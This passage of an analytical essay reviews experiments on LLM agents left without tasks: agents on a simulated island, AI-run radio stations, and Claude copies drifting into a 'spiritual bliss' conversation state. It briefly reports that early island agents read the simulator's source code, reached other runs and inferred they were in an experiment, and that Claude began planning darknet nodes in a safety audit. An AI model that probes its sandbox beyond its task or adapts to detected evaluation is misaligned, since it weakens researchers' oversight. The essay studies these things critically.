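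Two results suggest that agents weren't leaving the solution alone because using it looked like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning, and it found that agents that ignored a solution typically never mentioned it. Allowing more reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b more likely to follow up a discovery on Terminal-Bench, from 17.65% at the lowest setting to 45.69% at the highest, which would be odd if it were deliberately avoiding the file. A smaller worry is that the study may have undercounted interaction. It searched the agents' commands for the name of the solution, and if that search missed calls to the editor, it would have missed agents that opened the file there.

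Engländer and colleagues also claim that the configurations with the most curiosity perform best on the original tasks. Their results on prompts fit this claim, but the editor improved performance while reducing curiosity. A tool can help an agent finish its task partly by giving it less reason to look at anything else.

This is a reason to doubt that more tools automatically lead to more exploration. It is weaker evidence about agents without a task, because they don't have a bug to fix as a reason to ignore a strange file. Results with an editor are also a poor guide to the effect of web access, which gives an agent information it could not otherwise get. Szeider leaves the effect of different tool sets on task-free agents to future work.

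### Four radio stations with web access

The start-up Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Each agent started with the same prompt and $20, and had full control over music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. The agents also had to find their own sponsors. They could search the web for news, read and answer posts on X, and check their listener numbers.

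The prompt assigned each agent a task, "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit", and added that, as far as the agent knew, it would broadcast forever. The task had no end point and left nearly everything about the programmes to the agent.

The Decoder reports that four entirely different personalities emerged. Some of this is compliance, because each agent was prompted to have its own personality. The rest is hard to attribute to the models, because each ran only one station. Grok's three runs in the notebook experiment fell into three different groups, so a second Grok station might have sounded quite different from the first. Andon Labs also ran the Gemini station on three versions of the model during the half year. It calls that station's development a "jargon spiral". An agent's past output may be one cause, because if old broadcasts stay in its context or memory, the model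 keeps reading its own stock phrases and is more likely to use them again.

News could interrupt such a spiral, because it contains subjects and words that the agent didn't produce. But the agent chooses what to search for, so one that keeps returning to the same subject can keep fetching more news about it. All four stations had web search, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of each agent's choices. Separating the two would require several stations running the same model version, some with a fixed archive of news and others with none.

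## Single agents with a body on a simulated island

An agent with a body in a physics simulator keeps getting results it didn't choose, such as a block falling off a tower whether or not the agent expected it to, while an agent that searches the web chooses what it will read about. In the main part of the island experiment, which came out in October 2026, Cloos and colleagues ran 13 agents on Claude Opus 4.7, each alone for thirty hours on its own copy of the island.

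### The island

The island has platforms of various heights, two high points called the Peak and the taller Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent has six actions: it can move to a position, jump, stop, pick up an object, place it, or throw it in a chosen direction at a chosen speed. There is no score. The simulator handles gravity and collisions, with one special rule that makes up to eight new cubes appear when the rock hits something with enough force. Objects that fall into the water are gone until the next reset.

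The agent gets a text description of the island instead of an image. The description lists the name, position, size and colour of every object, and the result of the agent's last action, such as "PlaceFailed:Occupied". The agent sends its commands from a terminal, so it can also write programs that move its body. One agent wrote a long script that lays out a Christmas tree in cubes.

Every hour, the scaffold restores the island to its original state and clears the agent's context, keeping only the agent's files. Cloos and colleagues added these resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. A "thirty-hour run" is thirty separate one-hour sessions, and at the start of each the agent receives the message "Begin" and rereads its notes. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would stay active for thirty hours without the resets.

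In early runs, the agents had access to more of the computer. Some read the island's source code, and some found other runs and started interacting with them. Others worked out from the folder structure that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing, much as the notebook agents did. The researchers then confined each agent to its own files and its own island.

### One agent over thirty hours

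In its first hour, Agent 9 tried and failed to reach the top of the Spire, and it recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. In hour 2 it tried placing the rock again at a greater height, and the rock stayed there. The agent set the rock on the platform next to the Spire, stacked two cubes on top, climbed up and jumped across.

In hour 3, the agent threw the rock and noticed an extra cube. It threw the rock several more times, watched the number of cubes rise, and concluded that it could make as many as it wanted. In hour 4, it used 31 cubes to spell its name on the ground. In hour 5, it tested how far it could throw the ring and lost it in the ocean, then built a heart out of cubes as a memorial.

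The agent spent hours 10 and 11 on sports. It used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at ten cubes set up as bowling pins. The simulator would not let the agent place an object on top of its own body, so to wear the ring, the agent left it at the spot where agents return after falling off the island, walked over the edge, and reappeared inside the ring.

From hour 15 onwards, the agent arranged the same cubes, rock and ring into a different pattern on the ground each hour: a sundial, a star, an octagon, several constellations. The second half of the run was therefore close to a single activity, and most of the variety came in the first half. Perhaps the agent ran out of new things to do on a small island that returned to the same state every hour. Or perhaps reading its own notes at the start of every session kept it repeating the same activity. Adding a new object to the island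 halfway through a run would help to distinguish these explanations.

### How identical starts diverged

All 13 agents started with the same island and the same files. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Five of them used the rock as a step, and the other three stacked a column of cubes. Four agents built a tower at least ten blocks high.

Twelve agents wrote down that combining a jump with a move gets them onto platforms. Agent 12 did not, and it never got onto one. It recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by about 0.02 metres, while agent 9 measured a lift of more than six units. Agent 12 probably checked its position at the wrong moment. Based on this mistake, it told its future self that climbing was a dead end and not worth any time.

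With climbing ruled out, agent 12 drew one figure an hour from hour 2 to hour 30, including a compass, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of a session, it checked its list of past figures and chose one that wasn't on it. The agent built by Nachkov and colleagues tended to repeat tasks when its memory had no record of them. Agent 12 kept a good record and didn't repeat itself, but the record only added variety to what it drew.

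This suggests how small accidents become large differences. Two copies of a model make slightly different choices in the first hour and write different notes, and each copy starts every later session from its own notes. One could test this by starting several agents from agent 12's notes after hour 2. If most of them spent the next day drawing, the notes would be responsible. If they took up climbing, there would have to be another reason agent 12 never did.

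### When agents rested

Some agents, including agents 11 and 12, spent part of their time doing nothing. In hour 17, agent 9 finished a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and answered the next few automatic messages with just a full stop.

These pauses are hard to interpret. The system prompt tells the agent that a message will arrive whenever it ends its turn, and that it should not waste time in an endless loop of replies. A full stop is the shortest possible reply, so a "rest" may just be a model with nothing to add and no way to leave. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes how agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the ocean, built a memorial from four cubes, walked around it, and stood at its centre for the rest of the session. A map of the agent's positions would show that it had stopped moving, but not that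 it was standing in a memorial.

Some pauses were productive. In hour 7, agent 1 decided to do nothing and watch the island's clock. It noticed that its notes gave the clock rate as 600 ticks per second, measured the rate, and found it was 62. It then rechecked other values that it had marked as verified and corrected its recorded jump height.

### What the agents had learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals, with one hour and a fresh island for each goal. They compared these agents with 13 beginners that used the same model and scaffold but had only blank memory templates. The model did not change during the thirty hours, so whatever the experienced agents had learned was in their files.

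| One-hour goal | Agents with thirty hours | Agents with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-block towers: agents that built more than two | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Five-block towers: most by any agent | 16 | 6 |
| Objects placed on the Spire, average | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Throwing a block onto the Spire from the ground: agents that failed | 3 of 13 | more than half |
| Tallest single tower | similar | similar |

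Twelve cubes are enough for two five-block towers, so an agent that builds a third must have found out that the rock makes more cubes. The difference between 8 and 2 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.04 by Fisher's exact test). The throwing result is weaker than it sounds, because p would be about 0.23 if seven beginners and three experienced agents failed.

A beginner could also discover the rock's secret within the hour. One built two towers, declared that this was the maximum possible with 12 blocks, and saved its notes. It then looked for things it hadn't tried. It practised jumping, climbed a platform to fetch the rock, put the rock down, and spotted a thirteenth cube. It threw the rock to check, collected the new cubes, and built at least five towers. It would have scored two if it had stopped when it thought it had finished, but it kept exploring, and the scaffold was presumably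 still prompting it to continue.

For the tallest tower, experience did not help. Two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any beginner.

Nathan Cloos told Czech television (ČT24, *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*) that the gains are causal evidence that the agents' play shares some underlying mechanisms with human and animal play, in that it helps them get better at other things. But the comparison is between thirty hours of self-chosen activity and no experience at all. An agent told to test every action systematically might have written better notes in three hours. Showing that play in particular is a good way to learn would require a group that spent the same thirty hours on assigned practice, and perhaps another that received notes written by a different agent.

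### Editing the notes

To find out which notes mattered, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one belief from an agent's memory files. They ran the edited agent and the original five times on each of the four goals.

Agent 2 knew that throwing the rock makes cubes. After an edit removed this knowledge, its average fell from six towers to two, which is as many as the original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other goals stayed the same, so the edit removed only its ability to make more cubes.

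Agent 7 wrote in its notes, falsely, that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them instead. The agent had all the information it needed to build well, because the interface offers a place action that works, but it followed its own advice and didn't use the action. Deleting this advice raised its score on the tallest tower significantly. On their project page, Cloos and colleagues describe a false belief about placement that cut one agent's tower count by a factor of about ten.

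Agent 1 had a note on how to throw a block much higher by jumping first. Without that note, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds, but it got more objects onto the Spire when the goal was to get as many up there as possible. It apparently went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower per object but fails less often. So a true belief can also lower a score if it leads the agent to use a method that suits a different goal.

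With five runs on each side, the researchers' rank test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008, because there are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five. Five runs are still enough to detect a large effect. The changes also fit the content of the deleted notes, which would be unlikely if they were noise. But all five runs start from one agent's notes, so they show what those notes do, not how often agents write such notes. The researchers also chose which three agents to edit, so these may not be typical of the 13.

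The memory template has instructions to label unverified beliefs and to rewrite a belief as soon as something disproves it. Agent 12 still labeled a claim "verified" when it was wrong by a factor of several hundred. The template didn't prevent false beliefs, and it may have made the agent trust this one more in later sessions.

Agent 10 corrected its own mistake. In hour 22, it wrote a program to juggle two blocks, which reported ten successful cycles out of ten. The agent recorded the result in its memory and built a "Juggler's Monument". Then it tried fifty cycles, and the program finished them all in 2.4 seconds. Since a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, the agent realized that it had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. It added a wait, got one good cycle and a miss, lengthened the wait, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It then rewrote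 its notes and marked the earlier record as invalid.

Both agents could learn from acting on the island that a belief was false. Agent 10 repeated the activity, which gave it another chance to find out, while agent 12 had a note against trying again. The most damaging false beliefs are probably the ones that discourage an agent from running the test that would expose them, and feedback from the environment can't do much to correct those.

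### A throwing technique the designers did not know about

The people who designed the island had not known about the technique that agent 1 used on the Spire. In hour 6, the agent threw a block straight up in mid-jump. A throw from standing had reached a height of 19.55, and the agent expected this one to reach about 26 because the block would start from higher up, but it reached 32.24.

The agent suspected that the block had picked up some of the body's upward speed. To test this, it decided to throw the block while falling. If only the starting height mattered, this throw would still go higher than the standing one, but if the block also took on the body's speed, the fall would lower its peak. The agent wrote down its prediction that the peak would be lower, threw the block, and measured 16.27, below even the standing throw.

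The island's code confirms the explanation. A thrown object starts with the velocity

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v_body,

where s is the requested speed (at most 10 metres per second), d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up, and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body. A full-speed upward throw from standing therefore starts at 16 metres per second. If the body is rising at 10 metres per second, the block gets an extra 3.5, and if the body is falling at that speed, it loses 3.5.

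The designers didn't know about the last term because GPT-5.5 had added it when generating the island's code from their general description. In reality, a thrown object keeps all of the thrower's velocity, so the idea is ordinary physics that any of these models has read about many times. It is still impressive that the agent noticed a discrepancy, admitted that it couldn't explain it, and designed a test that could have proved it wrong.

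It was less careful afterwards. In hour 7, it tried several delays between the jump and the throw, found that the shortest (0.10 seconds) gave the greatest height, and called it optimal without trying anything shorter. Later it predicted a peak of about 54 from a raised platform and measured 62.03. In another episode, an agent concluded that the ring flies further because its shape is aerodynamic, although the island has no air.

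Cloos and colleagues chose agent 1's experiment as an illustration, but six of the 13 Opus agents made the same discovery and backed it with a test, between hour 5 and hour 23. None of the 13 Sonnet 4.5 agents or 13 Haiku 4.5 agents did. However, those agents had only ten hours, and only three Opus agents had made the discovery by hour 10. A difference of three in 13 versus none in 13 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.22).

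### Removing the curiosity file

An obvious objection is that the agents were curious because they were told to be. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* notes that nobody asked the agents to invent games, but that their "soul file" described them as "naturally curious". The file also says they love exploring.

Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without it. They also cut the system prompt down to the workspace's location, a statement that the workspace persists, and the address of the island's interface. These agents had no name and were not told that they were beings living in a world. After thirty hours, the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

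This is the experiment's best evidence that the activity does not depend on a disposition prompt. The file and most of the prompt were removed at the same time, but the range of activities stayed about the same, so most likely neither has much effect on the activity.

However, a fairly large effect can go undetected in only five runs. If only one of the five had reached the Spire, compared with eight of the 13 agents with the full prompt, Fisher's exact test would give p ≈ 0.29. The difference would pass the usual threshold only if none of the five had reached it (p ≈ 0.04).

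The measure also doesn't capture how often agents did each activity. A language model read each agent's final memory files and ticked off a list of twenty activities and techniques. Bowling once in thirty hours counts as much as bowling every day, so an agent that was half as active could get the same ticks. The two analyses that look specifically for play don't cover these five runs. Agents seem to keep most of their range of activities without the curiosity file, but it is less clear how much time they still spend on them or how playful they still are.

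Other parts of the setup still pushed the agents to act. They had the memory templates and the hourly restarts, and, most importantly, the scaffold still sent an automatic message with instructions not to stop and to do whatever they wanted. An agent that can't end its run and has only blocks and hills around it will probably do something with the blocks eventually. I think a more informative experiment would leave out the curiosity file and either replace the automatic message with a bare "continue" or give the agent a way to end its run.

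### Other models on the same island

The model affected what the agents did more than the curiosity file did. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These agents spent thirty hours on the same island, with the full prompt and the file. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Opus agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported laying a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files than the Opus agents did.

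| Model | Runs | Episodes of play that a language model identified | Episodes per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15.0 |

Each of these models ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the assistant may account for part of the gap. Comparing models within the Claude family reduces this problem. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 collected about five times as many points as Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play, and Sonnet 4.5 was in between. Opus is both the largest and the newest of the three, so it is unclear whether size, training or something else explains the difference.

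The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents did not explore widely, although they had the same responsive world as the Opus agents and a file that described them as curious. A responsive world is therefore not enough to make an agent explore widely. The experiment also doesn't show that a responsive world is necessary, because it didn't include runs in which Opus 4.7 had the same prompts and memory but no island. The notebook experiment can't serve as that comparison, because it used other models and prompts.

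The world's effect on what agents believe is much easier to see. The o3 agent in the notebook experiment could only predict that its method would work. On the island, agent 9 learned that the rock can be placed after all, agent 10 lost its juggling record, and agent 1 confirmed a theory that might have failed. In each case, the agent got a number or an object that it could not have produced by writing. This may also be why the island agents ran so many experiments, since an experiment is only worth running if the agent can learn something from the result. One could test this by giving Opus a simulator that reports success for every action and seeing whether it stops experimenting.

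### Whether this is play

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour has four features that classic studies associate with play.

- The agents make up rules and challenges. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- They return to old activities and vary them. The same agent started with throwing and catching one block and worked its way up to juggling a block, the rock and the ring together.
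- They pretend. Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand where the hour hand should be.
- They pursue goals for their own sake. In hour 22, agent 1 took a walk through the cubes it had scattered, because it knew that the reset was about to erase them.

These are observable behaviours, and the researchers sensibly leave open whether the agents experience any fun. The results therefore depend on how the behaviours are identified. For the total of 682 episodes across three models, a language model read the transcripts and notes of each run and looked for at least one of the four features. The researchers told it that finding none was acceptable and that speech alone did not count.

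They also counted a new goal the agent had set itself as a challenge of its own invention. Agents without a task have no other kind of goal, so nearly any organized project on the island could qualify. The catalogue includes agent 1's remeasurement of the clock, which most people would call checking one's work. In the separate scoring of the three Claude models, a subject that decides to build a tower, widens the base when it wobbles, and finishes it gets 50 out of 100 for self-direction, which is enough for the tower to count as an episode. Claude Opus 5 did this scoring. It wasn't told which model had produced which transcript, but it may still favour the kind of story that a related model tends to write. Cloos and colleagues don't describe a comparison with human raters.

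Some of the features may also come from the design of the experiment. Every hour, the agent finds the same objects in the same places and reads a list of what it did with them before. Doing something similar but slightly different is a natural response, and it would count as recurrence with variation. Make-believe is also hard to score, because the judge is not allowed to count words as evidence, and a cube on an agent's head is a hat only because the agent calls it one. Agent 1 did go on to write scripts for walking with its hat, try to add a second, and eventually balance three cubes on its head, which is hard to describe as anything but play.

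The agents impressed Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, but she told MIT Technology Review that she would like more evidence about the mental processes behind their behavior. According to UNN, she thinks the models may be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish that they are. Gordon Burghardt, whose work on animal play supplied some of the criteria, agrees that the agents meet some of them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

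The disagreement is largely about whether behaviour is enough to show play. Biologists infer play from an animal's behaviour partly because the animal has not read descriptions of play, whereas the model behind these agents was trained on many, along with descriptions of bowling and stories about what a character alone on an island tends to do. Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorized examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned things about an unfamiliar world and used them later. This is a good reply about the physics, since no training text describes how this rock behaves, but it doesn't cover the games, temples or memorials, which are familiar human forms. Phillip Isola, a co-author of the paper, seems to accept much of this. *Media Monitor* quotes him as saying that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play" and that it had learned from human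 culture before it reached the island.

Two experiments could give better evidence about motivation. On this island there was nothing useful to do and no way to leave, so an agent that juggled for an hour wasn't giving anything up. If it still juggled when it could leave, or when it could earn something by doing a dull chore, the claim that it juggles for its own sake would be much stronger. The second experiment would build on work by Schulz and Bonawitz, cited by Cloos and colleagues, which found that preschoolers explore more in play when the evidence about how something works is confounded. Researchers could put two new objects on the island, one whose behaviour is obvious after a single throw and one whose behaviour has two possible causes, and measure how long agents spend with each. A model that is only acting out scenes of play would have little reason to spend longer with the second.

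## Two copies of a model in open conversation

Unlike the agent on the island, two copies of a model in an open conversation have each other to talk to but no environment that can prove them wrong. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing, reports what two copies wrote to each other after minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want".

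### From greetings to silence

The copies began with greetings and remarks about meeting another AI model. In 90–100% of the conversations, they quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely, and their language became poetic and spiritual. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. These often included Sanskrit words, strings of emojis, or messages that were blank or contained only a stage direction for silence.

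Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The conversations approached a common end state, but the card doesn't describe any test of whether they returned to it after being disturbed.

Anthropic counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 95.7 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. Even the most common emoji, a dizzy star, appeared in only 65.5% of conversations, and folded hands appeared in 42.5%. Spiral emojis averaged 15.0 per conversation, but roughly nine-tenths of them came from a single conversation that contained 2,725.

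Later accounts sometimes overstate how often the bliss state occurred. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that over 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression. The card gives the 90–100% figure for the turn to philosophy and reports the spiritual ending only for "most" conversations. The researcher who set up such conversations at Anthropic said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them ended in something like bliss, but this was an impression from reading transcripts.

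The same drift occurred in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role. It entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these conversations. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude started by planning a network of darknet nodes and ended with Japanese words for emptiness and a title of the Buddha. A task seems to make the drift much rarer but does not prevent it. However, Claude's partner in this example was also an auditor rather than a second copy in open conversation.

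When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. Some of the near-silence in the longer conversations therefore probably occurred because the scaffold kept prompting the copies for replies after they had run out of things to write. The island agents that answered "continue" with a full stop were in a similar position.

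### How copies amplify a shared leaning

In these conversations, each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt. Both copies run on the same model, so they have the same tendencies. If one copy's reply mentions consciousness, the other's is likely to add to the subject, and the first copy then gets it back in a stronger form. A human might change the subject, and a simulator might return an error, but here all the new text comes from the same model.

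Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares this to an image generator that repeatedly works from its own pictures. A bias too small to notice in one picture can become extreme after many rounds. Alexander suggests that Claude has a slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, and that this bias compounds as the conversation goes on.

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Let xₜ be the share of reply t that deals with spiritual themes, starting from x₀ = 0, and suppose that

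xₜ₊₁ = b + g·xₜ, up to a maximum of 100%.

Here b is the share that the model adds without encouragement, and g is how strongly it responds to the theme in the message it has just read. Suppose b is 2%. In the last row of the table, an outside influence removes a quarter of the theme before each reply, which reduces the effective g from 1.2 to 0.9.

| Invented example | Reply 1 | Reply 7 | Reply 14 | Reply 30 |
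| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g = 0.8 | 2% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| g = 1.2 | 2% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| g = 1.2, with outside correction | 2% | 10% | 15% | 19% |

If g is below 1, the theme settles at b/(1 − g), and if g is above 1, it grows until it fills the reply. The first reply is the same in all three cases, so testing single replies would not show which kind of conversation will follow. A modest amount of outside correction can make a growing theme settle if it brings g below 1.

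Real conversations are more complicated because the model reads the whole history instead of only the last message, and themes compete with each other. Also, not every leaning grows. Ko and Geiping had copies of a model discuss 20 controversial topics without assigned sides, and had each copy fill in a questionnaire about its opinion after every turn. Each model's opinions settled at their own level, as they would if g were below 1, instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Amplification therefore can't fully explain the bliss state without some reason why this particular theme grows.

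An agent working alone that rereads its own notes is also in a feedback loop, and some of Szeider's notebook agents filled their notes with philosophy about themselves. But a message from another copy arrives where a user's message normally would, and developers train models to be responsive to users. This could make a model more likely to build on the other copy's text than on its own notes.

### Newer models and other developers

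The bliss state is less typical of newer Claude models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for seven models, each with 200 conversations of 30 turns. The table shows the topics and endings for which the summary gives percentages.

| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness (about 35%) | – |
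| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (about 72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (about 50%) | Single emojis (about 65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emojis (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the copies are performing (about 46%) | Single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (about 50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end (55%) |

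The 35% for Opus 4 may be lower than the earlier 90–100% because the prompts were different and because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic.

According to the summary, bliss endings disappear from the 4.5 generation on. But in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not among the seven models, reached the bliss state. So did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, all within the first half of a 60-message conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

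Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort stretches of conversation into six ordered phases, and they counted the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss. A conversation that dwindles to single emojis might count as bliss on this scale but not on Anthropic's. The scale was also designed around the bliss progression, so no phase properly fits a conversation that ends in something like a project plan.

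Their prompt may also have contributed. It told the copies that they were AI agents talking to another AI agent, and invited them to explore any direction "that calls to you". This wording doesn't specify a topic, but its tone is already a little spiritual.

The February 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* used the plainer system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" with five open-ended openings and found other endings. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and kept revising them. In one conversation, they drew up a "Growth Contract" for career projects, and each asked the other for details of its job. Copies of Grok drifted into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. For example, after a few blank messages, one copy remarked that exchanging silence was the same loop in its final form.

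In the comments on the post, one reader reports repeating the set-up with GPT-4o and getting page after page about stakeholder engagement. Another doubts that the Opus 4.5 conversations used the plain system prompt, because the copies seemed to know at once that they were both AI models.

The conversations ended in ways that resemble what models from the same companies did alone. In the notebook experiment, GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy. The comparison is loose because the versions and prompts differ, but it suggests that a second copy mainly pushes a model further in a direction it already tends to take.

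### Changing the prompt or the partner

Telling the model to avoid the usual ending did not work for long. In the February post, GPT-5.2 was given nine rules, including bans on frameworks, versioning and decision trees, and was asked to talk like a person. The conversation began with reflections on being busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, one copy was offering a set of options that led to different ten-minute exercises, and the last message was a list of rules for writing a paragraph.

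A concrete topic alone didn't help much either. When the opening message was about climbing, the copies ended up repeating two short slogans about how gyms grade their routes. But with both the nine rules and the climbing topic, the copies stayed on climbing in all three runs and discussed footwork and grip in detail. One commenter's friend, who knows about climbing, thought it read like a conversation between people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it.

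Giving one copy the role of a human user also changed what the conversations were about, but they still escalated. Grok began with a complaint about a spreadsheet and ended with capitalised announcements about fantasy football and video games. In the same setup, Claude said a long series of goodbyes and closed an imaginary laptop.

Pairing a model with a different one might break the loop, since the two don't share all the same leanings. Ko and Geiping tested this in 20-turn debates among seven models. They converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared the final replies. Conversations between copies started close together and moved apart, each towards a region typical of its model. Repeated runs ended in similar regions.

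Their separation score is weaker evidence than these plots. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's endings. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score is always above 1, and two models with identical distributions of endings would score about 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2.

In mixed pairs, the two models' endings were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to its own copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual ending, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. These percentages are probably too high, because random variation in a model's usual ending can look like movement towards the partner. When models talked to their own copies, Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, and in mixed pairs it drew its partners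 into doing the same.

So a different partner changes how the conversation ends, but doesn't reliably stop the drift. In the February post, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it, and performed a ritual. Claude then pointed out that they were stuck in a pattern and amplifying their own outputs. Grok agreed, but they still ended by exchanging nearly identical lines of symbols. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* describes Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 escalating similarly, from discussing the nature of consciousness to using increasingly ornate language about cosmic comedy.

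Mixed pairs may repeat themselves less. A commenter on the February post measured how much each file of conversations could be compressed, a rough test of repetition. Six files from mixed pairs shrank by a factor of 3.2 to 3.8, and nearly all the same-model files by a factor of 9 or more. However, files that hold more conversations or store the same text twice would also compress better, so the difference may have little to do with which models were paired.

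None of these experiments compared pairs with and without tools. In a simulated forum, Claude agents still started discussing consciousness after about 20 turns, so having posts to read and answer is not enough to prevent it. A code interpreter might work better, because it can return something that neither copy wrote. GPT-5.2 would be a good model to try this with, since its copies already produce plans that a program could test.

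### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the models are reproducing patterns in their training text, which includes a great deal about enlightenment and plenty of fiction about machines that wonder whether they are conscious. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) shows that Claude would discuss spiritual themes with a human after modest coaxing, well before the Opus 4 card. Training text explains where the material comes from but, as with the notebook agents, it doesn't explain why models differ. Copies of GPT-5.2, for example, end up writing procedures.

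Later training is a more likely cause of the differences. The February post repeated the conversations with versions of Olmo, an open language model, saved at different points in its training. At one stage, when the model was learning from example answers, every conversation became two messages repeated word for word. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300, four of five conversations consisted of meditative phrases and leaf emojis. The underlying text was the same at both points, so the later training must have affected how the conversations ended. The exact pattern is uncertain because there were only five conversations per version.

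This doesn't show that training for warmth is responsible. Warmth would explain the gratitude and the readiness to build on whatever the partner writes, and in the illustration it might raise g for any theme. But warmth by itself doesn't explain why a conversation would turn to Sanskrit rather than stakeholder engagement, and GPT-5.2's copies got stuck without showing much affection. The most direct test would be to train two versions of one model that differ only in warmth. A simpler test would be to instruct one copy to be friendly but sceptical.

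The February post suggests that long conversations may instead gradually weaken the effects of later training, so that the model becomes repetitive, like a raw text predictor. Verbatim loops fit this idea, but the more distinctive endings fit it less well, because GPT-5.2's offers to tailor a plan are typical of a trained assistant, and Olmo became more meditative as its training continued.

The drift might also reflect a stable preference. One commenter argues that only the model is steering these conversations, so where they go might show what it favours. The 13% figure gives this some support, since the theme returned even when the model had other work. But another commenter compares the drift to eating every crisp in a bowl, where habit can drive each step towards a result the eater would not choose. Claude showed no consistent preference between topics in Anthropic's separate test of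 task choices, although that test did not offer a spiritual conversation as such.

The conversations that the copies could leave also count somewhat against a preference for the bliss state, because the copies left before reaching it. At turn seven, however, nothing in the context showed where the conversation would lead. It would be fairer to wait until the copies had reached the spiritual phase and then let them continue, start a new topic or leave. If they continued much more often than copies given the same choice in the middle of an ordinary conversation, a preference would be more plausible.

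A finished conversation can affect what the model does next. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations in the context and then sent harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose in all five models that had room to improve, though only marginally in GPT-4.1 nano. The rise was larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, conversations that opened with an arithmetic problem also made harmful answers less common, so the spiritual content may not have caused the improvement.

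## Small simulated worlds that vary neighbours and scarcity

Two copies of a model in open conversation tend to amplify what they have in common, because each reads little besides the other's replies. On a simulated grid, an agent's position determines whose messages it reads. Researchers can change how far messages travel or how much food there is without redesigning the rest of the world. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, put ten identical agents on such a grid to see whether they would become different from each other.

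### Ten identical agents on an empty grid

The agents ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from July 2023, so what they could do is now history. They had no assigned personality and no memories, and only their numbers and random starting positions distinguished them. The grid measured 50 by 50 squares, its edges wrapped round, and there was nothing on it. At each of 100 steps, the scaffold called the model three times for every agent:

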